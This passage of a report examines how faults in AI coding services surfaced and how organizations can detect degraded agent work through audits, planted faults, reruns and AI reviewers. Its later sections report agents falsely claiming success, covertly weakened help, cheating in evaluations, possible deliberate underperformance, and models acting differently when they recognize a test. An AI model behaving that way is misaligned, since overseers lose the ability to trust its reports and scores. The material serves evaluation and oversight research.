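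The misrouting affected some customers much more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two customers could therefore give accurate but conflicting reports about whether the same model had become worse.

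Two more faults appeared on August 25 and 26. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in English answers, and code contained syntax errors.

The other fault was harder to find. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, dropping the unlikely ones and picking at random from the rest. To save time, Anthropic's servers found the most likely tokens with an approximate method, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the most likely token sometimes disappeared. In August 2025, they believed they had fixed the cause, a mismatch in how different steps rounded the numbers, and rewrote the code without the workaround. But the approximate method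 itself also dropped the most likely tokens for some combinations of model and workload. The workaround had hidden this fault for at least eight months.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the outcome could depend on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic tests its models with evaluations, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. These evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

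A fault that affects a small share of requests is hard to detect from an evaluation score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls to 79.4%. Chance alone often moves such a score by more than a percentage point. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall to 67%. That drop would be obvious, but only if the evaluation ran on the customers' servers while requests were being misrouted. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

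Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the routine change, but Anthropic had no good way to match complaints to infrastructure changes and did not immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

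InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. His point is a good one for the token-selection fault, because engineers can calculate the most likely tokens exactly and compare them with the approximate method's results, without judging the quality of any text. Such a test would have caught the fault only if it included the combinations that failed.

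Anthropic corrected the TPU setting on September 2 and the routing on September 4. On September 9, 35 days after the misrouting began, it confirmed in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), that bugs had lowered the quality of some responses.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the quality complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in Claude Code. The API, which customers' own programs use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected.

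On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. This setting determines how long the model reasons before it acts. Users had complained that the program sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

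Anthropic made this tradeoff deliberately and had announced it. The symptoms appeared quickly. For much of the 34 days, the company kept the new default and tried to get users to change the setting themselves, so a large part of the delay was in responding to the problem.

The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session record, so that at each step the model can use its reasons for earlier steps. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the session, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break the copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole session again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but the bug repeated the deletion at every later turn.

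Suppose a programmer at the insurer asks Claude Code to move the payout rules into one place, goes to lunch for an hour and a half, and then tells it to continue. The agent still has a record of the files it changed, but no longer has its reasoning for the changes. From then on it keeps only its latest block of reasoning. Users described Claude Code as forgetful and repetitive, and said it made odd choices of tools.

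The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code themselves. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle. Engineers also had trouble reproducing it, because an unrelated experiment was running on Anthropic's internal servers and a change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it could read all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

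The repeated deletions also forced the servers to process text again, which Anthropic believes used up customers' usage allowances faster. But on March 26, the day the bug shipped, an Anthropic employee announced that allowances would run out faster at busy hours, as VentureBeat reported, so customers whose allowances ran out early had little reason to suspect a bug.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Then the engineers investigating the complaints ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on April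 20. A drop that small might have lasted much longer if the engineers had not already been looking for problems.

### What 6,852 session logs showed

On April 2, while the caching bug was still active, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session logs. The logs contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which an agent reads or edits a file or runs a program. According to VentureBeat, she argued that since February the model had been reasoning much less, stopping too early more often, and editing code before studying enough of it.

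Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed the main conclusion. Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from users in February, and he said this changed only the display. If so, the logs could show less reasoning even if the model reasoned as much as before. His objection weakens her estimates of how deeply the model reasoned, but it has much less effect on the evidence for a shift from reading to editing, which is recorded in the tool calls. Cherny also named two changes that probably had affected users, the lower effort setting and "adaptive thinking". Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had made the default on February 9, lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn.

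Three weeks after her analysis, Anthropic published a report that disclosed the caching bug and described the lower effort setting as the wrong trade-off. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that her symptoms closely match the three causes in the report. The dates only partly support this, because the caching bug was a week old when she published and the word limit came two weeks later. Only the lower effort setting can explain much of what she measured, and it came too late to explain a decline that started in February.

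Adaptive thinking fits the February decline better. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that he had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all requested high effort. He said the model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off for now. Users who tried this disagreed about whether it helped. Anthropic's report does not mention adaptive thinking, and five transcripts are too few to establish it as the cause.

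Other public evidence was weaker than her logs. The benchmark maker BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy, but it had used six tasks the first time and thirty the second. An outside researcher pointed out that on the tasks included in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence on whether one service declined during March.

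Users also complain when, according to the provider, nothing has changed. After earlier complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic employee said that an investigation had found no widespread issue and that the company had not changed the model or the software that runs it, according to The Decoder. People may get used to a good model and start giving it harder work, so a new wave of complaints is only moderate evidence of a fault. Nolan reports that in 2026 Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. Customers who believed this probably took longer to recognize the problem.

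### Two incidents at OpenAI

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had a fault that lasted longer than any of Anthropic's. On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that an investigation had found no single large cause of a steady decline in quality. The team blamed several smaller issues and gradual shifts in behavior.

At least one fault remained. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a version that OpenAI released on October 1. A new security measure ran before the main program started, so the programs that Codex launched could have different environment settings from those in the user's terminal. These settings include, for example, the locations of other software. The affected programs switched to another way of working without showing an obvious error message. Fitch adds that the fault appeared only in release builds of Codex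 with certain setups, so developers could easily miss it when they tested their own builds.

Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with instructions for reproducing it, and OpenAI fixed it the next day. By then the fault had lasted 99 days, 69 of them after OpenAI had published its investigation. This account is Fitch's own, though his report and OpenAI's fix are both public. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex program that runs on users' computers, which gave him an advantage over Anthropic's customers, who could not have read the code that misrouted requests to Sonnet 4.

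Another fault came from training. In April 2026, a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. OpenAI published an explanation two days later. According to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), errors in training had affected every model from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, to GPT-5.5. The word was harmless and easy to search for. If the same errors had made the models slightly more likely to copy a rule instead of reusing it, users could not have found the problem by searching for a word.

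| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: wrong setting on TPU servers | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Claude: likeliest tokens dropped | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | About 10 and 18 |
| Claude Code: lower effort setting | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
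| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: limit on words | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |
| Codex: altered environment settings | October 1, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | 100 |

The table adds all three lags together. Except for the effort setting, repairs were mostly quick once engineers knew the cause, because a provider can correct a central service for all its customers at once. By contrast, NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, needed years to change how it got its software. But repairing a service does not fix the code that agents wrote while it was faulty. That code stays in customers' programs until somebody finds what is wrong with it.

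### Testing whether a provider has changed the model

A customer could also test the service instead of relying on impressions. Research on such tests has closely examined providers that secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one they bill for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyzes several ways a provider could do this. The provider might use a quantized copy of the model, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. It might also use another model for randomly selected requests, or recognize test questions and use the real model only for those.

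In model equality testing, a customer collects one set of responses from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. A rank-based uniformity test makes a similar comparison one response at a time. In a simplified version, the customer sends a prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 99 times, then uses the trusted copy to calculate how probable each of the 100 responses is and ranks them from least to most probable. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its response is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so over many prompts, about a tenth of its responses should rank among the ten least probable.

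Suppose responses from the cheaper model land in the bottom ten 30% of the time, because the real model would seldom write them. The customer uses 100 prompts and raises an alarm if 16 or more of the service's responses are in the bottom ten. With an honest provider, this happens by chance in 4% of tests. The table also gives the result for 2,000 prompts, with the threshold at 224:

| Share of requests answered by the cheaper model | Chance of an alarm with 100 prompts | Chance of an alarm with 2,000 prompts |
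|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 16% | 24% | Over 99% |
| All | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 0.8% and 16% shares come from the August 2025 misrouting. If misrouted responses had differed from normal ones as noticeably as the cheaper model's do in this example, a test with 2,000 prompts would probably have missed the problem during the fault's first three weeks. A full version of the test uses all 100 ranks, so it gets more information from each prompt. It would still have difficulty detecting a substitute whose responses closely resemble the original's, which may be true of a lightly quantized copy.

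Honest providers can also trigger the alarm, because adding hidden instructions or changing how randomly the model picks its tokens can shift the ranks. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for individual responses that look abnormal for the advertised model. Partial substitution adds such responses, while the settings honest providers change mainly shift all the responses together. On real responses and artificial mixtures, the test kept false alarms under control, detected low rates of substitution with few queries, and did better than adapted versions of the older tests.

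None of this would have helped much with Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic does not give customers a copy of its models to compare with, so they would have had to save responses from an earlier month. A test through the API would have found nothing, since the API had not changed. A test in Claude Code would have triggered the caching bug only if it paused for over an hour in the middle of a task. A test that detects a change in the responses also does not show whether they got worse.

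### When fewer people are looking

Anthropic said user reports helped it find the faults in both incidents. Many people use the same service and discuss it in public, which shortens the delay. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per week of recognizing a fault and reporting it in enough detail to be useful. With 500 customers, there is a 99% chance of at least one such report in the first week. If a supplier built an agent for only one company, the first such report would take 100 weeks on average.

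How soon a customer notices a drop in quality also depends on how they use the agent. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user as saying that a drop is obvious to someone working with the agent, but that in an automated process it goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream." The insurer would be in the second situation if its agent changed code overnight and a program accepted whatever passed the tests.

The table also includes only incidents that someone found. The misrouting continued at a low rate for 24 days before the routine change of August 29 made it much worse. Without that change, Anthropic might have corrected the routing months later while replacing some servers, without ever knowing it had been wrong. Nobody knows how many faults ended unnoticed, so the delays in the table may well be shorter than the average for all faults.

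Most of these faults were accidents, and the provider wanted to find them as much as its customers did. Anthropic wrote in its April report that it never intentionally degrades its models. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, which it had designed to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

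Critics objected within hours, after reading about the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page document that Anthropic published with the model. They had not noticed anything odd in the model's answers. Ordinary test prompts would not have triggered the restriction, and if Anthropic had left that paragraph out, a researcher who got a weak answer would probably have blamed the prompt. The company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible to users.

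## How an organization can detect degraded work by AI agents sooner

A company that relies on its provider's disclosures and other customers' complaints cannot control how soon it learns that the work has got worse. It can find out sooner by checking the work itself, and some checks are easier with an AI agent than with a human vendor.

### How agents differ from human vendors

Simula had to hire four companies to get four versions of its web system. A buyer can give an agent the same task four times and pay only for the extra computing. If the buyer suspects that its instructions were too vague, it can rewrite them and run the agent again the same day, which could shorten the recognition lag. The insurer's managers had no cheap way to test whether vague instructions were to blame when their first change ran late.

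Reviewing work at delivery is also cheap, and when a review catches a fault, the organization doesn't have to wait for symptoms to reveal it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude models reviewed proposed code changes at an average cost of between $0.002 and $0.12 per review.

Agents give reviewers far more work to check. Shen and colleagues cite data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request. They also cite a developer who, using an agent, submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one. If a company does not add reviewers, its existing reviewers fall behind or read less carefully. Faults they would once have caught then stay in the code until those faults cause trouble.

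One model may also work for every department and make the same mistake in all of them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) therefore recommends that hospitals monitor tasks as a group when they use the same ability, such as summarizing records. When the same fault is repeated across many programs, the symptom lag can be shorter. A fault with a 1% chance per month of causing trouble in one program has about a 39% chance per month of causing trouble in at least one of 50, although the company then has 50 programs to repair.

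The response lag could be shorter or longer with AI agents. A company can switch agents much faster than NAV could take its systems back from vendors. But an agent bears no liability, so any claim has to be against the company that sells or runs it.

The provider may also have replaced the model before its faults appear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Shen and colleagues were testing Opus 5.5 in early November. If a fault takes four years to surface, as the average security flaw in open-source code does, the buyer probably cannot rerun the model that wrote it to see what other mistakes it tends to make. Saving the agent's instructions, version and session logs at delivery would preserve some evidence of those tendencies.

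Researchers have tried some possible checks on AI models and AI-written code. Others come from human work and may not carry over to AI agents. None of the studies followed a company to measure how much sooner it found bad work.

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from | What it could shorten or reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random deep audits | Analogy with sampling inspection | Symptom and recognition lags |
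| Planted faults | Tests on AI-written code | How much the other checks miss |
| Capture-recapture estimates | Analogy with inspections by people | How many faults remain |
| Fixed tasks rerun on a schedule | Tests on language models | Both lags, when a service gets worse |
| Retained tests from earlier work | Tests on agents in benchmarks | Symptom lag |
| Trial maintenance tasks | Tests on agents in benchmarks | Symptom lag for poor structure |
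| AI reviewers | Tests on AI-written code | Symptom lag |
| Delayed payment | Analogy with theories of human work | Response lag |
| Staff able to inspect | Analogy with outsourcing cases | Recognition and response lags |

### Random audits of finished work

In a deep audit, an expert reads a finished change, runs it and looks for faults that the usual tests missed. The company picks the changes at random after delivery, so the sample represents all the work.

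Suppose the insurer's agents make 200 changes a week and 2% of them are faulty. Experts audit 5% of the changes and catch half of the faults in those they audit. The expected number of finds per week is

200 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The experts therefore take ten weeks on average to find the first fault, by which time the insurer has accepted about 40 faulty changes. There is a 37% chance that they find none in the first ten weeks and a 5% chance that they find none in the first thirty. Auditing twice as many changes would cut the average wait to five weeks. So would catching every fault in the ten changes the experts already audit each week, which may be cheaper if they miss faults because they are in a hurry.

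The audit takes ten weeks to find the first of many faults. It has only a 2.5% chance (5% × 50%) of catching any particular faulty change, so it leaves nearly all of them in place. It is more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes the agents make, because staff can then search the rest of the code for the same kinds. If half of the 40 faulty changes had the same cause, the first fault found would have an even chance of leading staff to about twenty faults.

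The audits also give a rough estimate of the overall fault rate, but it is too low because the experts miss some faults. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with this problem. If experts find faults in 1% of the changes they audit and catch half of the faults present, the true rate is about 2%. The insurer needs another way to find out what share of faults the experts catch.

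### Planting known faults

A company can test its checks by planting known defects in copies of its programs and counting how many the checks catch. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes. Each change had to pass automated checks and then a review by an AI model. Together these stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the automated checks alone would have missed most of them.

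The results depended heavily on which model reviewed the work. Of the 47 defects that reached review, different models caught between 31 and 46. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes, and the models that caught the most defects rejected the most clean changes. In most of those rejections, the reviewer named a real weakness in the code or its tests, but each rejection required another submission and review.

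A checker can also catch a much smaller share of mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in research papers. It did better on mistakes in formulas than on those in the text.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of the catch rate. If the insurer plants 20 faults and its experts catch 10, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. If the audits then find a fault rate of 1%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 3.3%, and chance variation in the audits widens that range further. With 100 planted faults and 50 catches, the interval for the catch rate narrows to about 40% to 60%.

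Invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones. Briand and colleagues reduced this problem in a study of inspections by professionals by putting back defects that people had originally made in the same documents. The insurer could likewise put faults it has already repaired, including a copied payout rule, into a copy of the system that never processes real claims.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

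Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. Researchers have used this method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection. If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ faults, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, one estimate of the total is

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

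a formula that *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) attributes to Chapman. If two reviewers find 10 faults each and 5 are the same, the estimate is (11 × 11) / 6 − 1, or about 19. They have found 15 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first one did. This does not hold for AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared which planted errors six AI systems found in astrophysics papers. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both found exactly the same errors.

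Suppose a program has 20 faults, two reviewers find 10 each, and the correlation is 0.4. On average, they will both find 7 of the same faults, for a total of 13 different faults. The formula gives an estimate of about 14 faults in the program, so the insurer would conclude that one remained when there were actually seven.

Poor matching can instead make the estimate too high. If staff in the first example had noticed only 3 of the 5 matches, the estimate would have been 29 instead of 19. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. With two AI reviewers and careful matching, the estimate is probably best treated as a rough minimum.

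### Rerunning the same tasks

Random audits are a poor way to notice that an agent has become slightly worse. Suppose its success rate on the insurer's tasks falls from 80% to 77%. The insurer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this drop (the power). If it audits different tasks before and after, each period needs about

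(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 tasks.

The insurer needs to audit 2,900 tasks from before the drop and another 2,900 from after it. At ten audits a week, each set would take over five years. That rate is enough only to detect large drops. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 audits, or eight weeks, in each period.

Rerunning the same tasks removes differences in difficulty between samples. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a version of this test at Amazon to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. Their test uses only the tasks whose result has changed. If 10% of results change, detecting a three-point drop requires rerunning about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03², or 870, tasks. The agent would then fail about 57 tasks it had solved before and solve about 30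 it had failed.

In their experiments, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%, and the test did not flag changes that provably leave a model's answers equally good. They also recommend leaving out tasks whose result is unlikely to change, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. Agents may give less stable results than models that answer short questions. If 20% of the results changed between runs, the insurer would need about 1,700 tasks.

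With automatic scoring, the insurer could run all of these tasks in a few days or less, so the delay in detecting a decline would depend mainly on how often it ran them. Weekly runs tested at the 5% significance level would give two or three false alarms a year, about half of them apparent improvements, so the insurer should repeat a bad run before complaining to the provider. The tasks also have to resemble the staff's real sessions, including long breaks like those that triggered the Claude Code caching bug.

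A cheaper check can show when a full run is worthwhile. Some providers report the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request one token of output per query and compare the averages of these numbers over time. Their method detected changes as small as one additional training step and cost a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Like the tests for substituted models, it can show that something has changed but not whether the model has become worse.

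### Old tests and trial changes

A buyer can keep the tests from every earlier change and run them all on each new one. In SWE-Maintain, agents that built on their own code had no clear disadvantage as long as that code passed the earlier tests. Two of the study's testing practices would also suit a buyer. For 108 of the 300 changes, Pan and colleagues wrote tests from the instructions, without looking at the developers' solution. They also retired the tests for an old behavior when a later change deliberately replaced it.

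An organization should run the tests itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents worked through 69 programming projects of 5 to 15 steps, with each step building on the agent's earlier code. The agents often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole project. When they failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

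Agents' work can also pass weak tests and still be faulty. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 agent-written solutions that had passed a benchmark's original tests. Some of the stricter tests check for things the task didn't require, so the true share of faulty solutions is probably lower.

In a trial maintenance task, the buyer duplicates the program and has somebody make the kind of change the program will probably need later. This might have revealed the insurer's eleven copies, which no test of payouts would have done. If the insurer had tried adding a new deductible in June 2020, it would have seen the slow work seven months sooner. One slow change would still have been weak evidence, but with agents the insurer could run many trial changes cheaply and compare the results with the same trials on an older version of the program.

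*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a method that a company could copy. It turns a benchmark task into a first change and a later one that depends on it, then compares how the later change goes when an agent wrote the first one and when a person did. It concludes that agents' code is harder to maintain and that the difficulty builds up as others reuse or extend the code. This conflicts with the result from SWE-Maintain, perhaps because the two benchmarks used different tasks and models. A company therefore has good reason to run trials on its own code, and to have people do some of the trials if people will have to maintain that code.

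### Agents checking agents

Few companies can have people read 200 changes a week closely, so many add an AI reviewer. The 90 agent-written changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment had all passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude models reviewed the changes, each at three effort settings. They accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Every model did better with more effort.

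If one incoming change in six is wrong, the best of these reviewers would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. The reviewers may be better than this suggests, because 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong failed a test of something the task may not have required.

Running the same reviewer twice probably adds little. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the changes a second time, it gave the same verdict on all 20. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the author tends to share the author's blind spots, and that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself.

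Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a different model catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

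Reviews by the same model can still help. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models recognized the flaw in their own insecure code in 70 of 89 cases when asked to look for one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped Codex but not Claude, possibly because Claude had already caught most of its errors while writing. Reviewers can also report bugs that don't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which a person working with an AI critic reported fewer such bugs than the critic alone.

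Adding more agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

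With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on patient records, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

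Reviews within the team did not reliably close the gap, whether the programmers checked each other or the manager checked everyone. Prompting the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any file.

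A buyer could copy this by making one agent responsible for running the finished program as a user would. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and on a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and the lack of checking explained it less well. They also measured a choice between two stated goals, which is different from overlooking a hidden fault.

### Models that recognize tests

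Scheduled tasks are less informative if an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

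A model that considers this possibility may still work as usual, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large change in behavior on a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and a very obvious hint.

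Good scores can also come from cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make its scores an unreliable guide to its ability.

Random audits avoid much of this problem because the company chooses which changes to check after the agent has finished them. Scheduled tasks should look like ordinary requests and reach the agent through the same product the staff use. They should also be private. Given only the descriptions of public Django issues, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines already in the descriptions. It had probably seen many of those fixes in training, so an old public bug would be a poor test of whether it can still solve new ones.

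### Payment terms and staff skills

A buyer that delays payment can respond to faults without first winning a refund, though it still needs another way to find them. The delay also gives the vendor a reason to be careful, as in the theory of deferred pay. The insurer could hold back part of the price until it has run a set of trial changes six months after delivery.

Withholding payment should work better with a software company that uses agents than with the provider of the model. The provider may charge only a few dollars for an agent-written change, while a fault in it may cost thousands to repair, so withholding the fee would be a weak threat, especially if the provider has thousands of other customers. A vendor waiting to be paid also has a reason to hide problems, so the buyer would need its own access to the code and the agent's logs.

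All of these measures require people who can tell good work from bad. Companies that outsourced often lost such people, and a company whose agents do all the programming could lose them too. Ten two-hour audits a week would take half of one programmer's time. Experts took much longer than two hours to read the four small programs in the Simula experiment, so two hours may be enough to audit a single change but not a whole system.

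The insurer could also have its own programmers make some changes by hand, which would keep their knowledge of the code current and give managers a basis for comparison. A programmer who had recently changed a payout rule would have known about the eleven copies and could have told the managers in January 2021 why a two-week job was taking six weeks.
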